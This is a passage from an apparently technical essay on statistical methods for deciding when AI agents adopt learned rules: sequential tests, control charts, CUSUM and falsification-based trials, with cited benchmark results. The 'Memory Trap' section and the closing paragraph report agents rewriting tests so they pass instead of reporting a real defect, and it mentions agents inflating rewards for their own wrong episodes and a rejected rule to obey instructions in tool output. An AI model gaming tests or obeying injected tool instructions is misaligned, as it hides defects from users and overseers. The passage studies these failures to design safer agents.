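| Stochastic, 0.5B | 20.7 / 0.3 | 82% / 33% | −5 / 0 |
| Stochastic, 1.5B | 15.3 / 0.3 | 72% / 33% | −3 / −1 |
| Stochastic, 3B | 13.3 / 0 | 100% / 0% | 0 / 0 |

In the controlled regime, PACE kept only the one real improvement in every run. Of the edits that the greedy rule kept, a third were harmful at 1.5B and 10% at 3B. PACE's 20-point advantage at 3B is uncertain because the greedy runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 30 points over five runs. PACE also stopped many comparisons early and used about 18% fewer problem evaluations than the greedy rule (1,712 against 2,080 at 1.5B).

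PACE's 33% shares of false edits in the stochastic regime are misleading because each rests on a single edit. At each of the two smaller model sizes, PACE kept only one edit across three runs. That edit was false, and the average counts the two runs without edits as 0%. The greedy rule made over a dozen changes per run, nearly all useless. Those changes clearly hurt only the smallest model; at 1.5B, the loss was within the noise.

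Results on a second arithmetic test and a set of multiple-choice science questions followed the same pattern. When ZayxShawn made the planted flaw milder, so that fixing it was worth 18 points, PACE gained 14 points with no false edits. The greedy rule gained all 18, but 17% of the edits it kept were harmful.

A paired test with a fixed number of problems did as well as PACE in the controlled regime and almost as well in the stochastic one. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from requiring solid evidence, whether or not the test is sequential. A sequential test needs fewer evaluations, and the designer does not have to choose a sample size in advance.

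ZayxShawn also tried an online false-discovery-rate procedure, which adjusts the threshold from one candidate to the next to limit the expected share of false discoveries. It kept no edits in the stochastic regime, which was fine, but it was too cautious in the controlled one. At a strict error level of 1%, it missed the real improvement. With 20 problems, it gained 41 points, compared with 58 for PACE. PACE found the improvement at every setting, with error levels from 1% to 10% and 20 to 80 problems.

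The number of candidates an agent tests still matters, because PACE's guarantee applies to each one separately. An agent that tries 200 worthless edits at a 5% level may keep up to ten of them. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) instead divides a single risk allowance among all the changes in a run. PACE's guarantee also doesn't account for a proposer that adapts its edits to earlier results on the same 40 problems. ZayxShawn leaves the effect of this adaptation to experiment.

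The experiments were small. The models were tiny by current standards, each condition had three to five runs, and the agents edited only prompts. A prompt edit resembles a standing rule because both affect all later work, but PACE did not test rules that an agent drew from its own episodes.

### A second test, on newer models

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) tested PACE under more realistic conditions. The agents could change their memory, reasoning instructions, information routing and workflow as well as their prompts. The experiments used two newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash, on two sets of reading questions and one of programming problems. Each agent had 30 rounds to improve, and the researchers repeated every condition five times.

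PACE again kept almost no bad changes. Its false share was zero in five of the six combinations of model and task and 6.7% in the other, while the greedy rule's averaged 45.6%. At some point in an average run, the greedy agent lost 5 points of performance it had previously gained, while the agents with PACE lost almost nothing.

But agents using PACE gained 22.4 points on average, compared with 23.6 for the greedy rule. The greedy rule finished ahead on the programming problems and on one of the two reading sets with both models. PACE accepted only about 8% of the changes that would have helped, while the greedy rule accepted about 51%. PACE presumably accepted the large improvements, since its final scores were so close to the greedy rule's. Gao and colleagues' own method, which limits the false share over a whole run and tolerates small losses, gained the most, at 24.8 points.

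These experiments weaken the case for strict testing, because accepting half of the good changes and many bad ones worked about as well as accepting a few good ones. The case for a strict test is stronger for rules like "always clear the cache first", because following them keeps the agent from seeing evidence that they are wrong.

### The numbers and outcomes the test needs

The main objection to sequential testing is that it requires a baseline rate, an alternative and a reliable record of what happened, which an agent rarely has.

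A wrong baseline is the more serious problem, because it invalidates the guarantee. Suppose the agent assumes that tests fail 10% of the time when the cache is harmless, but the true rate is 15%. The bets then favour the gambler, and the upper bound on the false-promotion probability rises from 5% to about 20%. With a true rate of 20%, the bound is about 60%, and with a true rate above roughly 23%, the agent is certain to promote the rule eventually. An agent with a short history should therefore use a cautiously high estimate of the baseline, or run paired comparisons as PACE does.

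A wrong alternative slows the betting test but doesn't invalidate it. The bets stay fair under the baseline whichever alternative the agent chooses, so the 5% limit still applies. The agent can also split its stake, betting half on a failure rate of 40% and half on 20%, and add the two accounts together. If the true rate is 40%, the first account has to grow at most 40-fold instead of 20-fold, which takes roughly two extra runs on average. If the true rate is 20%, the second account will eventually grow large enough, after around 80 runs.

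Ramdas and colleagues call this the method of mixtures. They also describe a plug-in method, in which the gambler estimates the alternative from earlier observations before each new bet. Johari and colleagues used a mixture for a commercial web-testing service that launched in 2015. In their simulations, a mixture whose spread was wrong by a factor of 10 lengthened the average test by less than 5%, and one whose spread was wrong by a factor of 1,000 only doubled it.

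An agent that counts to three hasn't avoided these assumptions either. It has only left them unstated.

The need for a trustworthy outcome is harder to avoid, because a sequential test assumes that the record it receives is correct. If the agent grades its own work too generously, more data will only make it more confident in a bad rule. Nakayashiki cites a study by Asadolahi and colleagues in which agents assigned inflated rewards to wrong episodes in their memory and then reused those episodes.

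Sengupta proposes that agents build their own verifiers where none exists. His system reads a description of a software bug and writes a test intended to reproduce it. It accepts the test only if the unrepaired program fails it. The official tests are kept out of the search so that they can measure the final result. With this and several other mechanisms, one model solved 28 of 52 programming problems instead of 24, and another solved 34 instead of 29. Each figure comes from a single run, so the gains could partly be luck. Sengupta also left the system's statistical gate for changes to the agent's software out of these experiments because it took too long to run.

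## The case for watching departures from a baseline

Every factory produces some defective parts. In the 1920s, Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories proposed responding to defects only when the production process had changed. On this view, an agent should write a rule when failures depart from their usual rate, and should ignore ordinary bad luck even when it looks striking.

Shewhart distinguished two sources of variation. Common causes are the many small influences that are always present, such as the unrelated faults that make 10% of tests fail in the running example. Special causes are exceptional, and someone can usually find and remove them. An update that makes the build system misread old cache files would be a special cause. (Shewhart called the two "chance" and "assignable" causes, and the statistician W. Edwards Deming popularised the newer names.)

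*Impact of Process Tampering on Variation* (Shraim, 2018) describes the two mistakes that Shewhart wanted to balance: reacting to a common cause as if it were special, and overlooking a special cause. The first mistake leads an agent to adopt false rules, and the second leads it to miss real ones.

### The funnel experiment

Deming used a funnel to show why people shouldn't react to every bad result. Someone drops marbles through the funnel onto a target, and each marble stops a little way off in a random direction. The best policy is to keep the funnel over the target. A conscientious person may instead move it after every drop to compensate for the last miss, shifting it three inches to the right if a marble stops three inches to the left.

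This doubles the variance. Put the target at zero, and let the funnel's position before drop n be fₙ and the random error of that drop be eₙ, with variance σ². The marble stops at

xₙ = fₙ + eₙ.

The person then moves the funnel by −xₙ, so its next position is

fₙ₊₁ = fₙ − xₙ = −eₙ,

and the next marble stops at

xₙ₊₁ = eₙ₊₁ − eₙ.

The correction cannot undo the last error and instead adds it, with its sign reversed, to the next drop's own error. These two errors are independent, so their variances add up to 2σ².

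Reshef, in *Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement*, tabulates fifteen marble drops under each of four policies. With the funnel left alone, the average squared miss is 7.6. Compensating for each miss raises it to 20.7, because successive errors in this short series often fell on opposite sides of the target. Aiming each drop at the spot where the last marble stopped makes the variance grow by σ² with every drop, and the marbles wander away from the target. An agent could drift in the same way if it kept revising a style guide to match its own latest output without going back to what the user asked for.

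Shraim had student volunteers test the idea with a catapult. When they left the settings alone, the distance between the upper and lower control limits, a measure of spread, was 11.1 inches. When they could adjust the catapult to hit a target at 80 inches, that distance grew to 28.1 inches, although their average shot landed about an inch closer to the target. This was a classroom demonstration with one team, so the exact figures don't matter much.

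Deming called such adjustments tampering. The Deming Institute gives the example of changing an organisation's policies in response to the latest employee survey. An agent tampers if it lengthens its summaries after one complaint and shortens them after the next. Useless precautions, such as "always clear the cache first", can also accumulate. A hundred test runs with a harmless cache produce about ten failures, so an agent that writes a rule after each failure will end up with about ten such rules.

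The argument depends on the errors being independent. Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objects that plants running continuous processes have actively adjusted them for decades with excellent results. By the algebra above, if successive errors have a correlation of ρ, compensating for the last miss gives a variance of 2(1 − ρ)σ², which is less than σ² when ρ exceeds one half. When a test server stays down all week, one failure predicts the next, and the agent should react at once. But it should stop reacting when the server comes back, so a temporary note suits this case better than a standing rule.

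### Control charts and three-sigma limits

Shewhart used the control chart to tell the two kinds of cause apart. The chart plots a measurement over time, with a centre line at the usual average and limits three standard errors above and below it. A point outside the limits is a signal to look for a special cause.

In the running example, the agent can group its uncleared test runs into batches of twenty and plot the share that fail. With a baseline rate of 10%, the standard error of that share is

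√(0.1 × 0.9 / 20) ≈ 6.7 percentage points,

so the upper limit is about 30.1%. Six failures in a batch fall just inside the limit, and seven raise an alarm. If the cache is harmless, about 0.24% of batches contain seven or more failures, which means one false alarm in about 420 batches. If an uncleared cache raises the failure rate to 40%, 75% of batches raise the alarm.

Setting the limits at three standard errors is partly a convention. Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2024), in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, recount that Shewhart first justified it with Chebyshev's inequality, which guarantees that at most about 11% of points from a stable process fall outside the limits, whatever their distribution. For normally distributed points the figure is 0.27%, or one in 370. The right limit also depends on how much harm false and missed alarms do, and a departure can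 be statistically real but too small to justify a rule. *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025) describes a factory where standard charts of temperature would have stopped production far more often than the existing rules did.

The agent also has to group its runs so that a special cause shows up as a difference between batches, as Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend. Suppose each batch mixes equal numbers of runs with and without a cleared cache. If an uncleared cache causes 40% of tests to fail, the chance that a batch raises the alarm drops from 75% to 20%.

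A single three-sigma limit is also slow to reveal small changes. If the failure rate rises from 10% to 20%, only 8.7% of batches reach seven failures, so the alarm takes about 230 runs on average. Engineers therefore often add run rules, which look for suspicious patterns across several points. One rule in Analyse-it's *Shewhart control chart rules* raises an alarm when two out of three consecutive points are more than two sigmas from the centre on the same side. In the running example, this means two out of three consecutive batches with at least five failures each. Adding the rule cuts the average wait to about 113 runs but increases false alarms from one in 420 batches to one in 185. Analyse-it advises choosing such tests before looking at the chart. An agent that searches its history for anything unusual is in effect applying a great many run rules at once.

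### CUSUM

A Shewhart chart with only a three-sigma limit judges each batch by itself, so weak evidence in one batch doesn't add to weak evidence in the next. E. S. Page's cumulative sum (CUSUM), published in 1954, carries the evidence forward. After each run, the score is

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + zₙ), with S₀ = 0.

Here zₙ is the log-likelihood ratio from Wald's test, which is +1.39 for a failure and −0.41 for a pass. The agent raises an alarm when the score reaches a chosen limit. Five runs that alternate between failing and passing give the following scores.

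| Run | Result | Change | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fail | +1.39 | 1.39 |
| 2 | Pass | −0.41 | 0.98 |
| 3 | Fail | +1.39 | 2.37 |
| 4 | Pass | −0.41 | 1.96 |
| 5 | Fail | +1.39 | 3.35 |

The score stays above zero after the first run, so the floor makes no difference in this example. It would matter if six passes came first. The CUSUM would be at zero after those passes, and the same five runs would still bring it to 3.35. An ordinary sum would fall to −2.43 after the passes and end at only 0.92. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes the score another way, as the largest total you could get by starting the sum at any past point.

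A CUSUM also needs little memory. *Lightweight Change Detection for Adaptive Collective Perception in Dynamic Environments* (2026) used one to help small robots detect changes in their surroundings. The CUSUM stored ten numbers, 40 bytes in all, while a rival method that kept every observation needed 82 kilobytes for 600 observations.

### Average run length and delay

A CUSUM stops only when it raises an alarm, so it will eventually raise a false one if the process never changes. Statisticians describe it by its average run length, the mean number of observations before an alarm. It should be long while the process is unchanged and short after a change, when it measures the detection delay.

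With a limit of 2.89, the upper limit from the SPRT example, a CUSUM on a harmless cache raises a false alarm about every 154 runs. That is far too often for an agent that tests all day. Raising the limit to about 6.85 lengthens the interval to roughly 8,400 runs, the same as for the chart with batches of twenty. At that limit, an alarm takes at least five failures. The table compares several monitoring rules, assuming that the change comes at the start of a batch or when the CUSUM is at zero. The CUSUM figures are approximate.

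| Monitoring rule | Average runs between false alarms | Average delay if failures rise to 40% | Average delay if failures rise to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven failures in a batch of twenty | 8,400 | 27 | 230 |
| The same, plus the two-out-of-three rule | 3,700 | 25 | 113 |
| CUSUM designed for a rise to 40% | 8,400 | 21 | 170 |
| CUSUM designed for a rise to 20% | 8,400 | 27 | 107 |

The CUSUM's advantage is largest for small, lasting changes, provided the agent has designed it for them. Zwetsloot and colleagues advise designing it for the smallest change that would matter in practice. They also recommend running a Shewhart chart alongside, which is better at catching large or brief disturbances. In a *GeomHerd* (2026) simulation, the CUSUM also detected gradual drift sooner, with a median delay of 28 steps compared with 49 for a Shewhart rule at the same false-alarm rate.

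The time a monitoring chart takes to raise an alarm can vary widely around its average. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, simulated CUSUM charts for checking whether a model's stated probabilities match outcomes. In one setting, the average time to a false alarm was 234 observations, but a tenth of the charts raised one within 41. After a change that doubled the odds of the event, the average delay was 37 observations, and a tenth of the charts took more than 76. An alarm after a few dozen runs can therefore be false even if false alarms are rare on average.

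CUSUM also has a strong theoretical justification. Gary Lorden asked which monitoring rule detects a change fastest in the worst case, among all rules whose average time to a false alarm is at least some chosen length. The worst case is the slowest detection over every time the change could come and every history that could precede it. For a CUSUM, detection is slowest when the history has left the score at zero.

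Lorden proved in 1971 that the CUSUM comes close to the shortest possible worst-case delay when false alarms are very rare. Fifteen years later, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts, Moustakides proved that it achieves that minimum exactly, for any chosen time to a false alarm. Under a less pessimistic measure, which averages the delay over the possible histories, another procedure detects late changes faster.

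These theorems rest on assumptions that an agent may not meet. *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) states the exact result for independent observations with the same distribution, and the agent has to know the failure rates before and after the change. The theorems also assume that the change lasts. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) points out that Lorden's criterion may be inappropriate when a change soon ends and a late alarm is useless.

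### What separates CUSUM from the SPRT

An SPRT and a CUSUM can use the same scores, but an SPRT tests which of two hypotheses has held throughout the record, while a CUSUM tests whether a baseline assumed to hold at first has since stopped holding. Fifty early passes therefore count against the rule in an SPRT, while a CUSUM drops them.

The SPRT also stops once it reaches a decision, whereas a CUSUM keeps running until it raises an alarm, which makes it useful for checking on a rule after promotion. According to *Many Steps into One* (2026), some of the counters that agents attach to their memories are already, in effect, CUSUMs. A CUSUM can also help date the change, because the last run with a score of zero is an estimate of when the trouble began. The agent can then look up which edits to the project arrived around that time.

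The SPRT suits a lasting preference better than Shewhart's criterion does. If a user has always wanted dates in DD/MM/YYYY, there is no departure to detect, but the agent should still learn the rule. Shewhart's criterion is therefore too narrow to apply to everything. Even in a factory, a stable process can perform badly, and Deming's advice in that case was to improve the process itself. In the last stage of Shraim's experiment, the volunteers held the catapult steady and released it the same way each time. The distance between the control limits fell from 11.1 inches at the start to 8.9, although practice may have helped. "Hold the catapult steady" was a useful rule even though no special cause had prompted it.

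### Finding a stable baseline

The most serious objection to this approach is that an agent may have no normal period to compare with. A factory may make the same part thousands of times, but a coding agent might run thirty tests on one project, switch to another and return to find half the code rewritten.

Quality engineers first set a baseline, in what they call Phase I. They collect initial results, look for outliers and for correlation between neighbouring results, and remove data only when they can trace it to a specific fault. Then they set the limits for later monitoring. An agent could do much of this from its stored episodes. It might find that network tests fail far more often than the others and need a separate baseline, or that failures tend to come in clusters.

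Phase I can't give an accurate failure rate from a small sample. Suppose the true baseline is 10% and the agent estimates it from fifty runs. About 11% of the time, it will see two failures or fewer. Two failures give an estimate of 4% and an upper limit of 17%, so four failures in a batch of twenty raise an alarm. With a harmless cache, this happens about once every seven or eight batches. About 12% of the time, the agent will see eight failures or more. Eight failures give an estimate of 16% and a limit of 41%, so a cache that makes 40% of tests fail will trigger the alarm in only 40% of batches, compared with 75% if the agent knew the true baseline. Zwetsloot and colleagues warn that charts generally need impractically large samples to perform as if the true baseline were known.

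Phase I also cannot show that the initial period was free of problems. If the cache has caused failures since the project began, the agent will record 40% as normal, set its limit at 73% and find nothing wrong.

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, ran into this problem when monitoring language models. Three fairly old models tracked budgets, inventories and similar records through conversations of 100 turns. When they were given the full conversation, their accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions got no harder. The decline began before any detector could establish a baseline. Şenol also simulated conversations that started at 80% accuracy and then got worse. With a single conversation, accuracy had to fall by about 50 points for detectors to catch the change within 33 turns at least 80%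 of the time. Pooling six conversations made a 20-point drop detectable, and pooling eighteen did the same for a 10-point drop.

An agent with long-term memory can pool its sessions in the same way if their tasks are comparable. It can sometimes also create a baseline on purpose. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) proposes running an agent repeatedly on identical tasks to measure its normal variation. A coding agent could similarly run an unchanged test suite fifty times overnight, but it can't ask a user to react to the same email repeatedly.

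Self-starting charts avoid a long Phase I by beginning after a few observations and updating the baseline as they go. Their performance depends heavily on the early estimates, according to Zwetsloot and colleagues. An updating baseline can also absorb the change the chart should detect. In the robot experiments, the estimate of normal conditions kept drifting toward the new conditions after a change, and the CUSUM stalled.

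*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) found problems with both fixed and updating baselines. The researchers simulated five agents that answered questions, exchanged answers and stored what they learned. Some of the correct answers changed over time, so healthy agents had to change too. A chart with a fixed baseline kept raising alarms about this ordinary learning, while one that used the latest 200 steps as its baseline raised few. The researchers then made one agent replace many of its answers with a fixed phrase. The updating chart caught the switch when it took 10 steps, but largely missed it when it took 800. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off between false alarms and missed gradual changes.

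An agent would also be watching many patterns at once. Bzik, writing for the standards organisation ASTM, warns that running many charts together produces too many alarms and suggests wider limits. An agent that charted a hundred unrelated patterns, each in batches of twenty, would get a false alarm about once every four rounds of batches.

Even a correct alarm doesn't identify the cause. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several things that can change after a model is deployed, including the prompts it receives, the retrieval system, the tools and the model itself. The alarm is a good reason to investigate and perhaps to write a candidate rule, but the agent can only find out whether clearing the cache helps by clearing it and comparing the results.

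## The case for trying a rule out before adopting it

A record in which failures keep following uncleared caches shows that the two go together, but not that clearing the cache would prevent the failures. Suppose the agent avoids the slow rebuild by leaving the cache uncleared mainly in the afternoon, when the test server is busiest, and the busy server makes 40% of tests fail whatever is in the cache. A count, an SPRT and a CUSUM would all lead the agent to promote "always clear the cache first", even though the rule wouldn't prevent any of these failures.

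An experiment can help show whether the cache or the busy server causes the failures. The agent tests the same version of the code twice in a row, once with the cache cleared and once without. If the cache is the cause, the uncleared run alone fails in 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% of these pairs, and the cleared run alone fails in 0.6 × 0.1 = 6%. If the busy server is the cause, each of these results occurs in 24% of pairs, so clearing the cache gives no advantage.

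A rule that helps in one place can do harm in another. On a machine without internet access, clearing the cache might delete components that the build can't download again. The agent therefore needs evidence that the rule helps where it should apply and does no damage elsewhere. PACE uses paired comparisons to measure the overall benefit of a change, but it doesn't search for places where the change does harm. The best time to look for such harm is before promotion, while the agent still sees runs in which the cache wasn't cleared.

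*COUNTERMEM* (2026) applies the idea to single corrections. Suppose a user asks for people aged at least 18 and the agent wrongly queries the database for ages above 18. The software runs the corrected query from the same database state and can store the correction if a checker confirms the improvement. It also stores when the correction applies, because a later request for people strictly above 18 needs the original query.

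### Rules that spread too far

A rule that has worked every time can still be dangerous outside the setting where the agent learned it. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten maintenance tasks in a row in which a program was correct and its test was out of date. Updating the test was the right repair each time, and the agents kept notes on what they did. In 50 new cases, the program was broken, the test was correct, and the agent should have reported the problem. One such case was a permission check that gave an unknown role administrator rights. In 82% of runs with its notes, Claude Sonnet 5 changed the test so that it no longer caught the defect, compared with 3% of runs without memory.

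Ten successes in ten sessions would satisfy most thresholds based on repetition. A single session was already enough to bring the rate to 54%.

Reading the notes isn't a reliable safeguard either. In a related experiment, Liang and colleagues had a model compare 599 notes with the instructions that had prompted them, and it rated 93% of the notes as broader. But these ratings didn't consistently predict how often the notes led to unsafe actions. To find out whether a note applies too widely, someone has to try it in situations where it shouldn't apply.

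### Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution

Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, built such trials into a method called Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution (FGSE). They first studied what happens without a trial. An agent wrote a free-form lesson after each episode, and the researchers compared its performance with and without the lesson. Many lessons helped on new tasks with the same underlying pattern but did harm on tasks that only looked similar. Broad lessons did the most harm. Errors also built up as the agent stored more lessons, especially when it kept every lesson that improved the original episode. The researchers could repair many harmful lessons by stating more narrowly when each one applied.

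FGSE therefore turns each lesson into a hypothesis with four parts: a precondition, a change in behaviour, an expected effect and a verifier. In one rule for an airline-booking agent, the precondition is that the user asks for a round trip and gives both dates. The change in behaviour is to select round-trip mode and fill in both dates before searching. The expected effect is a booking with an outbound and a return flight, and the verifier is a program that checks the booking database.

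The software applies the hypothesis temporarily, without writing it to memory, and runs the agent with and without it on the same tasks, called probes. By default it uses 40 probes of three kinds:

- Eight transfer probes meet the precondition but differ from the original episode in their details, so they show whether the rule helps on new tasks.
- Sixteen falsification probes try to expose an over-general rule. They include tasks near the edge of the precondition, tasks just outside it and look-alikes that need different behaviour.
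- Sixteen regression probes are tasks that the agent already solves and that the rule shouldn't spoil.

The probes come from archived tasks, variations on the original episode, and cases written by a language model. The software drops any probe that the verifier can't score reliably.

If J is the verifier's score on a probe x, from 0 to 1, the effect of hypothesis h on that probe is

Δ(x) = J(agent with h, x) − J(agent without h, x).

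FGSE then calculates three numbers. G is the average of Δ over the transfer probes. P is the share of falsification probes on which the score drops or the expected effect fails to appear. D is the average loss over the regression probes, where improvements count as zero so that they can't cancel out damage. With the default settings, the agent promotes the rule if

G ≥ 0.03, P ≤ 0.05 and D ≤ 0.01.

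One failure in sixteen is 6.25%, so the limit on P allows no failures at all.

If a rule helps but fails on probes that a narrower precondition could exclude, the software narrows the precondition once, builds new probes and repeats the test. If the rule fails the second test, the software rejects it. After promoting a rule, the software keeps a running average of its failure rate in use and stops retrieving it if that average exceeds 10%.

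The airline rule passed on the first attempt, with no failures on the falsification probes and regression damage of 0.6%. A calendar rule told the agent to edit the existing event whenever a request mentioned "reschedule". It raised the average score on the transfer probes by 10.4 points but failed on 3 of the 16 falsification probes, because it also applied when the user wanted to cancel an event or create a second one. The software then restricted the rule to requests to change the time of an event when exactly one existing event matched. The gain fell to 7.6 points, but the failures disappeared.

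FGSE rejected a third rule, which was to follow urgent instructions in a tool's output without checking them against the user's request. The rule helped on several transfer probes but failed on 5 of the 16 falsification probes, some of which contained malicious instructions. No narrower precondition cleanly separated the failures from the successes.

In one run, FGSE promoted 104 of 380 candidate rules. It rejected another 101 that had passed the test for benefit but failed an average of 23% of their falsification probes. Testing only for benefit would have promoted roughly twice as many rules.

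With DeepSeek-V3.1, a 2025 model, the agent using FGSE completed 39.8% of the web-browsing tasks in WebArena and 78.8% of the everyday-app tasks in AppWorld. ACE, which attaches vote counters to its rules, completed 26.4% and 68.2% with the same model. Of the rules FGSE promoted, 3.6% were harmful, meaning that they lowered scores on held-out tasks, compared with 7.9% for ACE. Tang and colleagues also tested FGSE with one part removed or replaced at a time.

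| Version | WebArena success | AppWorld completion | Harmful share of promoted rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full FGSE | 39.8% | 78.8% | 3.6% |
| No transfer probes | 36.8% | 74.9% | 8.2% |
| No falsification probes | 37.4% | 75.8% | 10.6% |
| No regression probes | 38.2% | 76.9% | 8.1% |
| No narrowing | 37.1% | 75.4% | 4.4% |
| No monitoring after promotion | 39.0% | 77.2% | 6.5% |
| Free-form lessons | 35.6% | 72.9% | 11.3% |
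| Language model as judge instead of a verifier | 36.7% | 74.1% | 9.4% |

Dropping the falsification probes nearly tripled the harmful share but lowered task success by only two or three points. A benchmark that measures only average success would therefore miss most of their effect. Without narrowing, the harmful share barely rose, but the agent lost useful rules that it could have repaired.

### How much a small trial can show

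Sixteen probes are a small sample. A rule that fails on 10% of such cases would pass all sixteen 19% of the time. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%, the agent would need 59 probes without a failure. Tang and colleagues prove a guarantee for a stricter gate based on confidence limits, but their main gate uses the observed rates.

Random failures cause the opposite problem by making the gate reject good rules. Suppose the agent tries "always clear the cache first" on tasks where the cache makes no difference and 10% of tests fail anyway. Each probe has a 9% chance of passing without the rule and failing with it. The rule has a 22% chance of getting through all sixteen falsification probes without such an accident, and a 5% chance of getting through the sixteen regression probes as well. Averaging several runs per probe wouldn't help, because by default even a tiny drop in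 the average counts as a failure. Tang and colleagues match the random seeds of the two runs where the environment allows it, which removes much of this noise. With an unreliable test server, the agent would have to tolerate some drops.

*Hypothesis-Driven Skill Optimization for LLM Agents* (Shang and Yang, 2026) describes a system that tolerates more noise by testing in stages. The system tries each candidate skill on 4 tasks where it should help, then on 8, then on 32, alongside a smaller number of tasks where it shouldn't interfere. To pass a stage, the skill must raise the success rate by at least 5 percentage points. If an agent solves about 40% of tasks, a useless skill will pass each stage by luck 35% to 40% of the time, but all three only about 5% of the time.

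The later stages proved necessary because, when a large model wrote skills for a smaller one, small early gains vanished or reversed in the second stage. In the runs that produced usable skills, the success rate on ALFWorld's household tasks rose from 40.5% to 47.4% with an 8-billion-parameter model and from 61.7% to 65.7% with a 27-billion-parameter one. The smaller model gained just as much when Shang and Yang randomly flipped 20% of the success and failure labels during the trials.

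### EvoBelief

FGSE tests whether following a rule helps. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, test whether a statement about the world is true, and leave the agent's planning software to work out what to do about it. Each hypothesis has the form

C ∧ A ⇒ Y,

which means that if condition C holds and the agent does A, outcome Y will follow. In the running example, C could be that the cache holds files from an older build, A that the agent runs the tests, and Y that they fail with a missing-symbol error.

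The software forms a hypothesis when a prediction turns out to be wrong, or when the agent lacks a fact that would change its next action. Evidence can come from an experiment or from an ordinary task that happens to test the hypothesis. If the condition didn't hold or the outcome was unclear, the result doesn't count for or against the hypothesis. The software can also keep several rival explanations, and it doesn't count an outcome as support for any of them if they all predict it. This last rule addresses the weakness in StepLearn's promotion rule, which would count a test pass after clearing the cache as support even if the tests usually pass without clearing it.

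A hypothesis becomes a standing rule when its support is varied enough:

episodes ≥ τ₁, objects ≥ τ₂ and independent tests ≥ τ₃.

For rules that carry over between episodes, Wang and colleagues require support from at least two objects in at least two episodes. At least one piece of this support must be independent of any decision that the hypothesis influenced. All readings from one experiment count as a single test. In DiscoveryWorld, where a task is one long episode, they instead require one successful prediction that the software fixed before the test.

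EvoBelief promotes a hypothesis to a rule only after a later event, independent of the one that suggested it, confirms the hypothesis. It also logs the successes a rule produces but doesn't count them as new support for that rule. Otherwise, an agent that always clears the cache would count every passing test as further evidence that clearing it works.

For example, while handling bread in ALFWorld task 74, an agent hypothesized that a fridge cools an object only if the agent is holding the object and standing at the open fridge. Its experience with a lettuce in task 76 supported the hypothesis. When the agent had to cool a mug in task 79, it followed the rule, walked to the fridge first, and finished in ten decisions. A control agent without learned rules tried to cool the mug from across the kitchen and never recovered.

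The table gives success rates in four environments. ScienceWorld is a text-based laboratory, MiniGrid has rooms with locked doors, and in DiscoveryWorld the agent has to discover hidden scientific laws. The model was GPT-5.4, except in MiniGrid, where it was Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Environment | Control without learned rules | Best rival | EvoBelief |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.8% | 61.9% | 76.1% |
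| ALFWorld, with recall of past episodes | 55.2% | 72.4% | 76.9% |
| ScienceWorld | 53.3% | 65.6% | 71.1% |
| ScienceWorld, with recall of past episodes | 58.9% | 67.8% | 72.2% |
| MiniGrid | 0.4% | 5.8% | 79.2% |
| DiscoveryWorld, reactor tasks (normal) | not tested | 0% | 83.3% |
| DiscoveryWorld, reactor tasks (hard) | not tested | 0% | 58.3% |
| DiscoveryWorld, plant tasks (normal) | not tested | 50.0% | 75.0% |
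| DiscoveryWorld, plant tasks (hard) | not tested | 75.0% | 83.3% |

EvoBelief's clearest successes came where a model's general knowledge was no help. In the reactor tasks, which required finding a formula that relates a crystal's properties to a frequency, EvoBelief solved 17 of 24 and the other methods solved none. The MiniGrid tasks included steps that models are unlikely to predict, such as closing a door before lifting a box, which explains why the other methods scored near zero. On a simpler version, the control agent scored 49% and EvoBelief 81%. EvoBelief's lead over the next-best method was too small to rule out chance in ScienceWorld, in the plant tasks, and in ALFWorld with recall of past episodes.

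These comparisons test the whole system, so they don't show how much the promotion rule contributed. Wang and colleagues tested the rule separately in MiniGrid. When the agent could act on a hypothesis after its first supporting instance, it solved 68.3% of tasks, compared with 69.6% under the full rule, which they report as a null result. MiniGrid is deterministic, so an action that works once will work again under the same conditions, and a second confirmation adds little. Removing the experiments cut success from 79.2% to 0.4%. The MiniGrid results therefore support running active experiments but not requiring a second confirmation.

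### Costs and blind spots

Trials use time and money that the agent could spend on its work. With FGSE's default settings, testing one cache rule would take up to 80 runs, 40 with the rule and 40 without. An SPRT needs about ten runs, which come from the agent's ordinary work. In the reactor tasks, EvoBelief could use 208 of its 320 actions for experiments.

*Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) evaluates agents on office software with hidden side effects. The agents tested 64 suspected rules in a fresh copy of the environment, averaging 13 to 19 interactions per test. They accepted 50 rules as proposed and 8 after revision, and left 6 unresolved. When the researchers skipped these tests with one model, it still completed 80% of its tasks, but the share of runs that complied with company policy fell from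 95% to 85%. With only 20 test tasks, that is a difference of two runs.

A trial can also miss the case that matters. Of the 54 rules these agents stored, 49 were fully correct, but the other 5 lacked some of their conditions despite the testing. Tang and colleagues' guarantee covers only the kinds of probes their software generates. A model that misses a limit when writing a rule may well miss it again when writing the probes.

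The choice of verifier matters just as much. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, the agents made the tests pass by rewriting them. A verifier that only checks whether tests pass would score this as a success and might approve the rule. To detect the rewriting, the verifier would need probes that pair broken programs with correct tests, and a check that the tests still catch the defect.

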